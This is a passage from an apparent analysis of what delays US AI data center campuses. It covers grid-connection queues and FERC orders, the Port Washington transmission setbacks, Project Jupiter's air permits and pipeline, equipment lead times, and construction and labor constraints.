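The research firm BloombergNEF estimated that the pause could delay 49.8 GW of data center load and cost developers up to $15 billion (Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*). Judging by the rest of the queue, much of that load might not have opened on time anyway. But for a project with a tenant and equipment on order, the audit adds at least four months of waiting. The project could recover some of that time if the audit removes enough speculative requests ahead of it. The law firm Seyfarth advised developers to test their schedules against further delay and to consider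 generating their own power.

### Federal rules

Federal rules on connecting large users mostly don't apply to ERCOT, whose grid has few links to other states. Elsewhere, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) has begun to claim more authority over how large users connect. In October 2025, the energy secretary, Chris Wright, directed FERC to consider rules for users above 20 MW. The commission then asked the public whether grid operators could finish studies within 60 days for users that agree to cut their demand.

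On June 18, 2026, FERC issued orders to six regional grid operators, which together serve nearly two thirds of US electricity demand. The orders gave them 60 days to justify their existing rules for large users or propose new ones, and cover new users of 50 MW or more on high-voltage lines. FERC wants studies that take 60 to 90 days, applications accepted at any time of year, and financial commitments that grow as a project advances, according to Wilson and Li. It also wants grid operators to consider equipment that gets more capacity out of existing lines.

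Wilson and Li expect the orders to shorten the queues eventually but to have little immediate effect. That seems right, since the regions are at different stages. The Southwest Power Pool, which covers much of the Great Plains, already had a process for large users, which FERC approved in January 2026. New York's operator expected to file its main changes by December 2026 and its rules for data centers beside power plants in 2027. The operator for much of the Midwest, where data center capacity has grown fastest, had not set a date.

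Grid operators that meet the 90-day target will shorten only the first part of the wait, the studies. If the studies used to take a year and the line takes three more, the total falls from four years to three years and three months. FERC's orders do not change how long a state takes to approve a route or how long crews take to build the line.

### Connecting sooner by agreeing to use less

A data center may be able to avoid some of the grid construction if it agrees to cut its demand when the grid is short of capacity. A new line may be needed for only a few hours a year, when air conditioning use is high or another line is out of service.

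Suppose the grid in an area can supply a 1 GW campus in full for all but 100 hours a year, when it can supply only 700 MW. A customer with an ordinary "firm" connection has to wait for the upgrade that provides the missing 300 MW. A flexible customer can connect now and use 300 MW less during those 100 hours. The reduction comes to 30,000 megawatt-hours, about 0.3 percent of what the campus would use in a year, or the same as shutting it down for 30 hours. If the upgrade takes two years, connecting early is well worth that loss.

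The campus can keep computing while it draws less from the grid by switching part of its demand to batteries or, if its air permit allows, backup generators. It can also pause a training run after saving its progress. The main difficulty is trust, because the grid operator needs to know that demand will fall within minutes every time, and a lender may worry about a data center without guaranteed power.

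FERC's June orders encourage grid operators to offer both permanent flexible service and an interim version, in which a large user takes whatever power is available until the upgrades are finished. FERC had already told PJM in December 2025 to create new kinds of service for data centers that sit beside power plants and can limit what they take from the grid, according to its *Order Regarding Intent to Act* (2026). But a plant that already supplies the grid can't switch to serving a neighboring data center until the upgrades that replace it are in service, according to JD Supra's *FERC Directs PJM to Facilitate Faster Integration of Large Electric Loads*.

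If a developer brings a new power plant, the Southwest Power Pool also lets the plant start sending electricity to the grid before it has finished the ordinary queue for plants, as long as it produces no more in any hour than a nearby large user is forecast to need. This helps with power supply as well as transmission.

Flexibility saves the most time where the existing lines are nearly adequate. It saves much less where a campus needs a gigawatt and the local lines can carry only a fraction of that at any time of year.

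### Port Washington

At Port Washington, Vantage Data Centers started building a campus for OpenAI and Oracle before the state had approved the power lines. The first phase has four buildings that will use 1.3 GW, according to ENR, although Construction Owners gives their capacity as 902 MW. The first figure is probably facility power and the second IT power, since their ratio is close to the 1.4 that Epoch AI assumes for developers of this kind.

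ATC asked Wisconsin's Public Service Commission for permission to build the lines in September 2025. It hoped to start work as early as May 2026 and to serve the data center by December 2027, according to Wisconsin Watch's *Wisconsin regulators send ATC back to the drawing board* (2026). This schedule was already fast, since some of the substations came from a regional transmission project with a deadline five years later. ATC took them over by arguing that it could finish them before the data center opened in early 2028, Kiefer reports.

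The commission accepted the application as complete on December 15, 2025, and the campus broke ground two days later (The Daily Reporter, 2025). The commission had 180 days to decide on the lines, and its chair could add another 180 (Public Service Commission of Wisconsin, *PSC Statement on Ozaukee County Distribution Interconnection Project*, 2026). A decision on the campus's power supply could therefore still have been a year away at groundbreaking.

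ATC then kept changing its plans. By August 2026, it had filed or refiled 564 documents, according to *Regulators Force Do-Over For $1.7 Billion Data Center Power Line Plan* (Schulz, 2026). Around the end of July, We Energies told investors that the project was on schedule, according to *We Energies says Oracle dispute won’t derail Port Washington data center* (Wisconsin Watch, 2026). On August 6, the commission unanimously revoked its acceptance of the application, which neither ATC nor a ratepayers' group could remember it doing before. ATC argued that every application develops during review. The commissioners replied that neither their staff nor the public could follow what ATC was now proposing.

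ATC filed a new application in mid-September. The estimated cost had risen from $1.3–1.7 billion to $2.48–2.72 billion, and the $1.1 billion system for steadying the grid would account for almost all of the increase. ATC's *Ozaukee County Distribution Interconnection Project* no longer gives a calendar date for completion, but says that construction will start 31 days after the commission's written order and take about 17 months. Together with the commission's legal deadlines, this gives a range of possible completion dates.

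| If the commission approves the new application after | Approval | Start of construction | Lines in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days, having accepted it at once | March 2027 | April 2027 | September 2028 |
| 3 months to accept it, then 180 days | June 2027 | July 2027 | December 2028 |
| 3 months to accept it, then 360 days | December 2027 | January 2028 | June 2029 |

The first application took about three months to be accepted, so the lower two rows are more likely. In those rows, the lines would come 12 to 18 months after the original date of December 2027.

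The commission's vote caused only part of that delay. By the summer of 2026, ATC had moved the start of construction from May to December but kept its finish date, which left about a year to do the work. If the commission had approved the first application at its deadline in December 2026, and construction had taken the 17 months that ATC now expects, the lines would have entered service around June 2028. On those assumptions, the project was about six months late before the vote, and starting again adds 6 to 12 months.

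Seventeen months may be optimistic, since ATC expected a smaller project near Milwaukee to take about 20. The Public Service Commission of Wisconsin approved that project, which has 138-kilovolt lines, in November 2025. According to the commission's *Mill Road to Granville Transmission Line Project*, ATC expected to start building in February 2026 and finish in October 2027. The first Port Washington application covered 90 to 107 miles of new and upgraded line, much of it at 345 kilovolts, with four or five new substations.

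When it broke ground, Vantage still expected to complete the first phase in 2028. If it meets that date and the lines enter service in December 2028 or later, finished buildings will sit partly or wholly idle unless existing lines can supply some of them or Vantage finds another source of power. Any servers delivered in early 2028 could lose much of a year of useful life waiting for electricity.

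## Generating power on site

A company that can't wait for power lines can build a power station beside its data center. At least three of the seven US Stargate sites will use on-site gas plants, while Port Washington and two others will rely on the grid, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026). Epoch AI expects on-site generation to save time but raise costs.

On-site generation, or behind-the-meter power, replaces the wait for a utility with a wait for generators, an air permit and usually a gas pipeline. Oracle's Stargate campus in New Mexico, Project Jupiter, has had trouble with all three, and in November 2026 it had buildings but no power to run them.

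### What on-site power costs

The largest gas plants turn about 60 percent of the energy in their fuel into electricity. They use the hot exhaust from a gas turbine to make steam, which drives a second turbine. Small "simple-cycle" turbines have no steam stage and convert only 35 to 40 percent.

Generating a megawatt-hour of electricity takes 5.7 million British thermal units (Btu) of gas at 60 percent efficiency and 9.7 million at 35 percent. If gas costs $4 per million Btu, the less efficient plant spends about $16 more on fuel per megawatt-hour. A campus with a gigawatt of IT power draws about 1.3 GW in all, or 11.4 million megawatt-hours a year, so the extra fuel costs about $185 million a year. That is small beside the $26 billion cost of the servers and network equipment. Inefficient power is therefore easy to justify for a year or two if the campus would otherwise sit idle, but the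 extra cost adds up over the decades a power plant can last. Burning 70 percent more gas also makes an air permit harder to get and requires a bigger pipeline.

A campus without a grid connection also has to provide its own backup. When a power plant on the grid fails, hundreds of others can make up the loss, but an isolated campus needs spare generators that sit unused most of the time.

During training, a cluster's power demand can swing sharply within a second, because thousands of chips calculate at the same time and then pause together to exchange results. A large grid can absorb some of these swings, but a few turbines can't change their output that quickly, so a campus without a grid connection needs batteries or similar equipment to smooth the demand.

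### How many generators a gigawatt needs

The table compares ways to supply a gigawatt of facility power, using a typical size for each kind of generator. The count with spares allows for a tenth of the units, or two if that is more, being out of service at once. The delivery times for turbines and engines are rough figures for orders placed in late 2025 and may be longer now.

| Technology | One unit | Units for 1 GW | Units with spares | Order to delivery | Usual role |
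|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large gas turbine | 400 MW | 3 | 5 | 4 years or more | Permanent |
| Small or mobile turbine | 30 MW | 34 | 38 | 1.5 to 3 years | Bridge or permanent |
| Gas engine | 2.5 MW | 400 | 445 | 1 to 2 years | Bridge, permanent or backup |
| Fuel cell | 0.325 MW | 3,077 | 3,419 | 2 months at best | Bridge or permanent |
| Solar with batteries | Varies | 4 GW of panels, 14 GWh of batteries | More for cloudy weeks | 1 to 2 years | Permanent, usually with gas |

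Large turbines are efficient with a steam stage, but getting them delivered can take as long as getting a grid connection. They also need the most spare capacity. If one 400 MW turbine fails, a campus that needs 1 GW loses two fifths of that power, so it has to install five turbines, or 2 GW in all.

Small turbines, many of which derive from aircraft engines, need far less spare capacity. Some come on trailers, and a company can rent them without waiting in the manufacturer's queue. xAI rented turbines in Memphis, where they led to a dispute over air permits.

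Gas engines work like very large truck engines. They are usually more efficient than small turbines, and operators can switch them on a few at a time as demand grows. VoltaGrid, a power company that uses such engines, is deploying 2.3 GW for Oracle's data centers, according to Argus Media's *Energy Transfer to supply gas for Oracle AI* (2025). At 2.5 MW each, that would take 920 engines.

A fuel cell makes electricity from gas through a chemical reaction, without burning it. It turns about half of the fuel's energy into electricity and emits very little nitrogen oxide, the pollutant that causes the most trouble with permits. Bloom Energy, the main supplier to data centers, promises power in as little as 55 days, according to Nevokshonoff's *Cracks in the Pipe*. A gigawatt order would probably take much longer, since Bloom has a backlog of about $20 billion, and Oracle accounts for nearly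 70 percent of the part with named customers. Fuel cells can also face local scrutiny. In Vineland, New Jersey, developers had to defend their plans at a six-hour hearing, according to WHYY's *Vineland data center makes case for on-site power generation during 6-hour hearing*.

Solar power avoids both the air permit and the pipeline, but takes a lot of land. Panels at a sunny site produce about a quarter of their rated power on average, so a steady gigawatt takes 4 GW of panels. If the sun is strong for ten hours a day, batteries must supply 14 gigawatt-hours to cover the other fourteen, before allowing for losses or bad weather. At six acres per megawatt, the panels would cover 24,000 acres, about 17 times the area of Project Jupiter. Solar is therefore more useful for reducing a gigawatt campus's gas use than for replacing gas altogether.

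A "bridge" plant supplies the campus only until the grid connection is ready. Rented turbines and engines suit this role because they can move to another site afterwards, and owned ones can stay as backup. A campus can also keep using both on-site and grid power, as Abilene does. A permanent plant makes the most sense where the wait for a grid connection would keep a bridge plant running for most of a decade anyway.

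### How air permits work

Burning gas produces nitrogen oxides, which help form ozone. Under the US Clean Air Act, the length of a power plant's permit review depends on how much pollution it could emit. In areas that meet federal air-quality standards, a simple-cycle gas plant is a "major source" if it could emit at least 250 tons of a regulated pollutant a year. The threshold is 100 tons for large plants with a steam stage, and can be lower still in areas that don't meet the standards.

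A major source has to install the best available pollution controls and model its effect on the surrounding air. The regulator has up to a year to decide once the application is complete. A minor source gets a simpler state review. New Mexico aimed to decide on Project Jupiter's first applications within 90 days, so staying just below 250 tons could have saved the developers about nine months.

Regulators normally calculate what a plant would emit if it ran at full power all year, unless the permit sets an enforceable limit. Suppose a gigawatt of small turbines with good pollution controls emits 0.1 pounds of nitrogen oxides per megawatt-hour. Over a year, the turbines would produce 8.76 million megawatt-hours and emit 438 tons of nitrogen oxides, which makes them a major source. If the developer splits them into two 500 MW plants and the regulator agrees to treat the plants separately, each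 emits 219 tons and is a minor source.

Splitting a plant doesn't reduce its pollution, so federal rules count equipment as one source if it belongs to the same industry, sits on adjoining land and is under common control. A developer who wants two minor permits has to argue that the parts fail at least one of those tests. Colin Cox, a lawyer at the Center for Biological Diversity, told the Albuquerque Journal that splitting was common in Texas.

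The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has made it easier to start building before the permit arrives. Its older policy barred most permanent work on a plant, including foundations, before the permit was issued. In September 2025, it issued guidance that allows earlier work on parts of a facility that don't themselves emit pollution, and said it would write this into its regulations. Developers can now do more construction while the permit is under review, but they still can't run the generators without it. In January 2026, the EPA also set less strict emission limits for temporary turbines that stay at a site for up to two years.

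### Project Jupiter's two gas plants

Project Jupiter will have four large buildings on about 1,400 acres near Santa Teresa, by the Texas border. STACK Infrastructure and BorderPlex Digital Assets are developing the site for Oracle, which will run it for OpenAI.

In November 2025, a company called Acoma applied for permits for two gas plants, East and West, with 41 simple-cycle turbines between them. It forecast that East would emit 248.9 tons of nitrogen oxides a year and West 249.97 tons, 60 pounds below the 250-ton threshold. KANW (2025) reported that together the plants would generate about as much electricity as the whole system of PNM, New Mexico's largest electric utility. Cox argued to Microgrid Knowledge that the two plants were one major source emitting 498 tons.

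In December, the state's Environment Department told Acoma that both applications were incomplete. According to Knuhtsen and colleagues, the department calculated that East could emit up to 521 tons and West up to 388, or 909 tons in all. To count as minor, each plant would have to keep to a limit far below what its turbines could emit, and the department considered the proposed limits too close to 250 tons to enforce.

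Acoma hadn't secured all the turbines either. The West application listed 34 units of two different models, and the mix would depend on which ones Acoma could buy. The department nevertheless ruled both applications complete on January 22, 2026. The developers had planned to begin operating in the last quarter of that year, but after the department postponed its decision from April to July, Knuhtsen and colleagues concluded that this date was no longer realistic.

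### The switch to fuel cells

On April 27, 2026, Oracle withdrew the turbine applications and applied to use Bloom fuel cells instead. The new plant would emit about 37 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, 93 percent less than the figures in the first applications and well below the 250-ton threshold for that pollutant. Its greenhouse gas emissions would fall less, from more than 14 million tons a year to 10 million, according to News From The States, because fuel cells still run on natural gas.

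The switch also restarted the review. In early June, Oracle (2026) announced that the state had ruled the new application complete and opened it to public comment, more than six months after the first applications. KANW (2026) reported that the hearing officer scheduled a hearing for October, then moved it to September at the developers' request.

In August, the advocacy group New Energy Economy asked the officer to throw out the application because the gas pipeline had no legal authorization. According to Searchlight New Mexico, the officer ordered the developers to say whether they had any other legal source of gas, then reversed his order. The state supreme court paused the case that month. On September 1, it refused to let part of the case resume (Bowling, 2026, *New Mexico's top court denies Project Jupiter request*). On September 17, it lifted the pause and denied an environmental group's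 challenge (Salas, 2026, *NM Supreme Court lifts stay on Project Jupiter permit*). By then, the hearing's planned start date of September 14 had passed.

The technical review was also unsettled. Searchlight New Mexico's *Environment Department emails raise questions about Project Jupiter emissions* (2026) reported on October 15 that recent modeling of the fuel-cell plant had doubled some estimates of pollutant concentrations. Two weeks later, Searchlight's *Tensions increase over tight timeline for Project Jupiter's air quality permit* (2026) called the permit timeline unrealistic, although neither the Environment Department nor the hearing officer would officially say so.

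On November 5, Gentin (2026) reported in *State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter* that the state and the developers had jointly asked to postpone the hearing. It was the first time the developers themselves had wanted to delay the permit.

### A pipeline without fast-track approval

The fuel cells need as much as 400,000 dekatherms (400 billion Btu) of gas a day. At 50 percent efficiency, they would produce about 2.4 GW, almost exactly what the campus is designed to draw. Turbines at 35 percent efficiency would produce only 1.7 GW from the same gas.

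All the gas would come through a single new 17.8-mile pipeline, Green Chile. In September 2025, the pipeline company Transwestern agreed with Green Chile Ventures that gas would flow by August 15, 2026. Knuhtsen and colleagues think Green Chile Ventures is an Oracle subsidiary. Transwestern didn't apply for federal approval until January 29, 2026, which left less than seven months for approval and construction.

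That schedule depended on a fast-track procedure for interstate gas companies. A company with a "blanket certificate" can build certain pipelines without a separate review if nobody protests within 60 days of the public notice. If someone protests, the parties have another 30 days to resolve the protest. If they don't, the project needs its own approval under section 7 of the Natural Gas Act, as FERC explained in an earlier pipeline case.

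In this case, FERC's staff protested on April 13 because Transwestern hadn't supplied a finding from the state's historic preservation office that the pipeline would not affect historic sites. Oracle and Transwestern asked for more time in early May but didn't get it. The 30 days ended on May 13, and the project lost its fast-track approval. FERC then asked for a full analysis of other routes.

The route crosses land that New Mexico holds in trust. The state's land commissioner, Stephanie Garcia Richard, refused permission in March and again on July 15, writing that the project would bring "no significant benefits for state lands" (Stan, 2026, *Pipeline for $165 Billion Oracle Data Center Delayed to Next Year*). Her office denied five related applications in all, including a lease for a meter station, ConstructConnect reported. Transwestern told FERC in sworn filings that it had no viable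 alternative route.

FERC's *Notice of Schedule for the Preparation of an Environmental Assessment* (2026) set September 4 as the date for the assessment and December 3 as the deadline for other agencies to decide on related federal permits. In August, Transwestern made February 1, 2027 its new target for delivering gas. Bowling (2026) reported in *New Mexico AG challenges federal commission's review* that New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, objected to FERC's assessment on October 5 because it left out the data center's emissions. He wants a full environmental impact statement, which could take much longer.

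Losing the fast track may have an upside for Transwestern. If FERC approves the pipeline under section 7, the company can go to court to take the land it needs by eminent domain, and the US Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that this power extends to state-owned land. Garcia Richard's term also ends at the end of 2026, and her successor may take a different view. But an eminent domain case would take time, and opponents could also challenge FERC's approval in court.

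Pipelines cause less trouble for many other campuses. A site beside a large existing pipeline needs only a short connection. A pipeline that stays within one state and carries only that state's gas generally doesn't need FERC's approval, which is one advantage of building in Texas.

### When power could arrive

Oracle said on its June 10 earnings call that it would deliver the campus to its customer in the first half of 2027. Knuhtsen and colleagues made their forecast of 2029 before Transwestern announced its new date and before Oracle's backup plan became public.

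The backup plan is to truck in gas. Nexithon Technologies' *Oracle's 2.45 GW Data Center Is Waiting on a 17-Mile Pipeline* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that Oracle has run a site near Salt Lake City this way for more than a year and may do the same in New Mexico. Trucked gas costs about four times as much as pipeline gas. If pipeline gas costs $4 per million Btu, trucking adds about $72 million a year per 100 MW. Oracle could well accept that, since the servers and network equipment for 100 MW of facility power cost about $2 billion.

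The number of truck deliveries is a tighter limit. If each trailer carries 400,000 cubic feet of compressed gas, 100 MW of fuel cells would need about 40 deliveries a day, and the whole campus would need about 1,000. Trucks could supply part of the first building, but the rest of the campus would have to wait for the pipeline.

The fuel cells also need an air permit, even if trucks deliver the gas. For Oracle to meet its date, the state would have to hold the delayed hearing and grant the permit early in 2027, and Bloom would have to install the fuel cells within a few months. That is possible for a small first phase but unlikely for much more. But if FERC approves the pipeline soon, 2029 looks late for first power, because a 17.8-mile pipeline should take months to build rather than years. Late 2027 or 2028 seems more likely than either forecast, unless a court orders a new environmental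 review.

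## Constructing and equipping the buildings

Buildings at Project Jupiter still lack power, but at other sites the power may be ready first, and the finish date can then depend on how long construction takes.

### From cleared ground to handover

A new building for about 100 MW of IT power might take 14 months from the first earthworks to handover, when it is ready for servers.

| Stage | Length in months | When it happens |
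|---|---|---|
| Earthworks, drains and buried pipes | 3 | Months 1–3 |
| Foundations | 3 | Months 3–5 |
| Steel frame, walls and roof | 4 | Months 5–8 |
| Electrical rooms | 6 | Months 7–12 |
| Cooling plant and pipework | 5 | Months 8–12 |
| Fit-out of the data halls | 5 | Months 9–13 |
| Commissioning | 4 | Months 11–14 |

These durations are rough because soil, weather and design vary a lot. The total is within the 12 to 18 months that the research firm Sightline Climate considers typical, according to TechSpot (2026). The six months from finished roof to handover are a month longer than Epoch AI's rule of thumb for reaching operation, and the same as Google took at its first Omaha building.

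Construction stages overlap, so the building takes less than the 30 months it would need if each stage had to wait for the one before. Crews can pour foundations at one end of the site while others are still leveling the far end, and electricians can start under the first finished section of roof. On a campus, the foundation crew moves to the second building while the steel goes up on the first.

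The shell is quick to build because it consists of a few kinds of large, simple parts. Cranes lift steel columns and concrete wall panels into place, and the same crew repeats the same job hundreds of times. Warehouses have much the same structure, so many contractors already know how to build it.

The electrical work is slower because power passes through a long chain of equipment to reach the racks. A substation transformer lowers the voltage from the grid. Switchgear (cabinets of circuit breakers) divides the supply and cuts off any part with a fault. Smaller pad-mounted transformers beside the building lower the voltage again, and more switchgear feeds the batteries and the data halls. Backup generators connect to the same system.

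Electricians have to connect thousands of cables between pieces of equipment and test each connection before switching it on. Pipefitters and controls engineers often need to work in the same rooms at the same time as the electricians. The crew can cover the hole left by a missing wall panel with a sheet, but a missing switchboard can leave a whole hall without power.

### Liquid-cooled racks

A cabinet holding 72 of Nvidia's GB200-generation chips gives off about 120 kilowatts (kW) of heat, roughly ten times as much as an ordinary server rack. The flow needed to remove heat is:

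flow = heat ÷ (heat capacity per unit of volume × temperature rise)

A cubic meter of air absorbs about 1.2 kilojoules for each degree Celsius it warms. If the air can warm by 10 degrees, fans have to push 10 cubic meters through the cabinet every second. Water absorbs about 4.2 kilojoules per liter per degree, so 3 liters a second would remove the same amount of heat. The newest racks therefore pump liquid through metal plates on top of the chips.

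The builders then need two sets of pipes. An outer loop carries heat from the building to the chillers or cooling towers, and an inner loop runs through the racks. Heat passes between the two in a coolant distribution unit, a cabinet with pumps and a heat exchanger. Dirt can block the narrow channels in the metal plates, so crews have to flush and filter the inner loop before they connect any servers. They also pressure-test the joints, since a leak could ruin expensive equipment. The halls still need some air cooling because the liquid doesn't reach every component.

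Dense racks need stronger floors and heavier electrical connections. They also heat up within seconds if the coolant stops flowing, so batteries must keep the pumps running until the generators start.

Cooling hardware isn't especially scarce. Gilbane, a large US builder, describes cases of manufacturers overproducing chillers and coolant distribution units in its *Construction Market Conditions Report Q2 2026* (2026). Knuhtsen and colleagues expect one kind of cooling equipment to become the next big bottleneck, but don't say publicly which. For now, liquid cooling probably adds more time for installation and testing than for waiting on equipment.

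### Commissioning

Commissioning is the staged testing of power and cooling before any computers depend on them. It begins at the factory, where the buyer's engineers watch the manufacturer test each large machine. At the site, engineers inspect each machine again, check its connections and start it separately from the others. They then test complete systems, such as one electrical room with its generator and batteries.

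In the final stage of testing, engineers run the whole building at full load and cause failures on purpose. The building has no servers yet, so they bring in load banks, which are large electric heaters that draw as much power as the racks will. Then they cut the grid supply. The batteries must take over at once and hold until the generators start, while the pumps keep the coolant moving. The engineers also switch off individual chillers, pumps and power feeds to check that the remaining ones can carry the load.

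Commissioning is hard to speed up by adding people. If a breaker trips when it shouldn't in the final test, engineers have to find the cause, correct the setting in every identical room and run the test again. It also needs a lot of electricity. A developer whose grid connection is late can do some of the tests with rented generators, but can't test the permanent connection until it is live.

### How long the equipment takes to arrive

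Most published delivery times come from companies that buy or sell the equipment. Gilbane surveys its own projects and suppliers. *Supply chain* (2026), by the construction consultancy Linesight, covers the Americas. Power Magazine's *Transformers in 2026* gives averages from a survey by the energy research firm Wood Mackenzie.

Recent figures for circuit breakers are scarce. Driver (2026) quotes contractors' figures in *The constraints that cause lead time delays for data centers*, but his company sells electrical equipment and benefits if buyers order early. For the largest breakers, the most recent average available, from Wood Mackenzie, is three years old.

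| Equipment | Weeks | Months | Source and date of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large power transformers | 128 on average | 29 | Power Magazine, second quarter of 2025 |
| Pad-mounted transformers | 68–113 | 16–26 | Gilbane, May 2026 |
| Medium-voltage switchgear | 38–63 | 9–14 | Gilbane, May 2026 |
| Low-voltage switchgear | 36–60 | 8–14 | Gilbane, May 2026 |
| Switchboards with power circuit breakers | More than 84 | More than 19 | Driver, early 2026 |
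| High-voltage circuit breakers | 151 on average | 35 | Wood Mackenzie, fourth quarter of 2023 |
| Large generators | 100–105 | 23–24 | Linesight, early 2026 |
| Large water-cooled chillers | 28–32 | 6–7 | Gilbane, May 2026 |
| Air-cooled chillers | 14–23 | 3–5 | Gilbane, May 2026 |

Gilbane's figures start when the buyer releases the order. They exclude the time needed to choose a supplier, approve drawings, witness factory tests and ship the equipment, which can easily add a few months.

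In the 14-month example, the generators should arrive by the start of month 8. If delivery takes 23 months, the developer has to order them 16 months before clearing any ground. A substation transformer that takes 29 months to deliver and has to be in place by the start of month 10 must be ordered 20 months before clearing. The developer can order large chillers when the earthworks begin.

Structural steel also needs an early order, because the shell is quick to build only if the steel is already on site. Gilbane put lead times at 22 to 37 weeks in May, and Skanska's *Supply Chain Analysis* (2026) put them at 40 to 50 weeks in the summer, with the longest waits near large data center campuses. The frame in the example goes up from month 5, so even with Gilbane's shorter lead times, steel ordered on the first day could arrive up to four months late.

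Sources disagree most about lead times for switchgear and transformers. Construction Digital's *Capacity Crunch Defines Construction Market Outlook* (2026) reports Skanska's figure of 60 to 100 weeks for both switchgear and pad-mounted transformers. Linesight puts much of the switchgear market in the low 30s to 40 weeks and sees modest improvement. Specifications probably explain some of the gap, since custom cabinets have to wait for engineers, unlike standard ones that can come off a production line. The Next Web's *US power firms scramble for transformers and turbines* (2026) reports that some suppliers have effectively sold all their switchgear through 2028.

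The Next Web reports delivery times of three to five years for the biggest transformers. According to pv magazine (2026), analysts at the accounting firm PwC estimate up to four years for high-capacity units. Rystad Energy's *Grid Equipment Market Outlook* gives lower figures, with more than 12 months for most power transformers and more than 24 for the largest. Patrick Tarver, a transformer broker, told Power Magazine that there was no shortage. He said he could deliver a standard substation transformer 12 to 14 months after the buyer approved the drawings, and blamed long waits on utilities' rules about which suppliers they can use.

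Tarver sells transformers, so he has an interest in making this claim, but it has some merit. A buyer who accepts a standard design from an unfamiliar factory can plausibly get a transformer a year sooner than average. Large transformers are usually custom-made, though, and a utility that has to operate one for decades has good reasons to be selective. For planning a frontier campus, a lead time of two to three years is a safer assumption.

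Waits for power transformers grew from about 78 weeks in early 2022 to 127 at the end of 2023, according to Wood Mackenzie, and had hardly changed by mid-2025. They may be growing again, since construction companies surveyed by S&P Global (2026) reported that transformer lead times were still lengthening.

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University forecast that the US will be almost 15 percent short of transformers over the next four years if demand stays high, and about 25 percent short if a trade disruption cuts off materials (reported in Tuddenham, 2026, *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion*). Data centers could account for up to two thirds of the expected equipment shortfall. But the researchers forecast enough transformers if demand grows modestly, so the size of any shortage depends heavily on how many data centers companies build.

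### How one part can delay a transformer

A transformer changes voltage in proportion to the ratio of turns in its two coils. With ten times as many turns on the grid side, it reduces 345 kilovolts (kV) to 34.5 kV. If the grid voltage drops by 5 percent, the output does too, which could disturb equipment in the building. A tap changer prevents this by disconnecting some of the grid-side turns. With 9.5 times as many turns instead of ten, the output returns to 34.5 kV.

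The tap changer needs bushings, insulated sleeves that let a live conductor pass through a metal wall without the current jumping to the metal. Suppliers quote three to five years for bushings for tap changers made by Reinhausen, a German company, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues. The transformer's manufacturer can wind the coils and build the tank while it waits, but can't finish the transformer or fully test it at high voltage without the bushings. Using another company's part may mean changing the design and repeating the tests.

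If a transformer's bushing takes 36 months and every other part is ready in 12, the bushing delays the transformer by two years. Many transformers still arrive in less than three years, probably because their manufacturers had bushings in stock or ordered them long before the customer ordered the transformer.

More factories will help, but expanding production can take two to three years. A large transformer plant that Hitachi Energy announced for Virginia in September 2025 should open in 2028. Knuhtsen and colleagues write that several big manufacturers, including Hitachi and GE Vernova, have already sold three to four years of output from their main product lines.

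### Paying for a place in the queue

The deposits that hold a place in manufacturers' queues favor rich buyers. Suppose a campus needs $200 million of electrical equipment and the manufacturers want 15 percent up front. The buyer has to pay $30 million, perhaps two years before the equipment arrives and before securing a tenant or a construction loan. A hyperscaler can easily afford that, and can use its place in the queue for another campus if the first one falls through. A small developer with one site may be unable to raise the deposit, and if it does raise the money, it could lose it if the county refuses permission.

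Rich buyers also benefit when other developers cancel orders, because the manufacturer offers each canceled factory slot to the next company in line. Many cancellations therefore wouldn't necessarily free equipment for newcomers. Driver reports that some buyers now reserve slots before choosing a site.

The Next Web reports that some buyers may be placing duplicate orders with several suppliers, much as developers apply for grid connections at several sites. The queues could therefore shorten quickly if demand weakened, but a developer that needs a transformer now still has to wait behind the duplicate orders.

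### The shortage of electricians

Data centers compete with hospitals, factories and laboratories for the same electricians and pipefitters. The supply grows slowly because an electrician's apprenticeship usually takes four or five years. Gilbane expects demand for electrical and mechanical trades to stay high through 2027 or 2028 in Illinois, Indiana, Wisconsin and Minnesota. The region includes Amazon's New Carlisle campus and Port Washington.

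Suppose a building needs 600,000 hours of electrical work. With 300 electricians working 50 hours a week, it takes 40 weeks. If the contractor can find only 200, it takes 60 weeks, and handover slips by nearly five months unless the schedule has slack. Hiring 600 wouldn't necessarily cut the time to 20 weeks, because the electrical rooms are crowded and many jobs have to be done in sequence.

Most data center projects offer bonuses or other benefits to attract and keep skilled workers, according to Gilbane. Knuhtsen and colleagues mention inflated wages and on-site housing at Abilene. Higher pay works for the company offering it, but partly by drawing workers from other projects. A manager at Skanska told Global Construction Review that such premiums had left some projects without enough subcontractors. Frontier clusters usually pay these premiums, so the shortage probably raises their costs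 more than it delays them. Remote campuses are more exposed to the shortage because almost all their workers have to come from elsewhere.

### Ways to save time

Ordering equipment early matters most, because faster construction doesn't help if the transformer hasn't arrived. Driver estimates that waiting for financing and permits before ordering adds most of a year to the schedule, or two years or more for substation equipment. But if the design changes after the order, the developer may end up with the wrong equipment, and a generator that arrives before its foundation is ready has to be stored and maintained.

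Reusing a building design makes early ordering safer, since equipment meant for one site can go to another. Crews also get faster, and engineers can reuse drawings and test procedures. Deloitte (2026), which puts lead times for some critical equipment at about 150 weeks, recommends repeatable designs for this reason. A company can't repeat a design forever, though, because new chips may need more power or a different cooling system.

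Factory workers can fit switchgear, batteries and controls into a steel-framed module while crews on site are still digging foundations. Once the module arrives, electricians only have to connect and test it. Gilbane reports a rapid shift to such modules, mainly because they need far less labor on site.

Modules don't solve a shortage of parts, because a late breaker still delays the module in the factory. Linesight found that the wait for cooling modules in the Americas rose from about 32 weeks in 2024 to 38 weeks from 2025 onward, because the modules need skilled factory workers and a lot of assembly. Modules therefore help most where equipment is available but electricians are scarce.

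An existing building, such as the old factory that xAI converted for Colossus 1, already has foundations, walls and a roof. In the 14-month example, work on the electrical rooms could begin at once instead of in month 7, which would save six months. The saving would be smaller if the floor couldn't carry liquid-cooled racks or the roof couldn't support cooling equipment. It would disappear if the electrical equipment arrived no earlier than it would have for a new building. At some sites, Meta has put computers in tents instead of buildings.

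Installing less backup equipment avoids one of the longest waits. A building with 100 MW of IT power and 130 MW of facility power needs 44 generators of 3 MW each to back up everything, before any spares. Five are enough if the owner backs up only the pumps, controls and network, and these use a tenth of the power. A power cut would then stop the training run, but it could restart from the last saved copy of the model. Partial backup therefore suits training much better than answering users' questions. It also leaves the owner with fewer generators to run when the grid operator asks it to cut demand.

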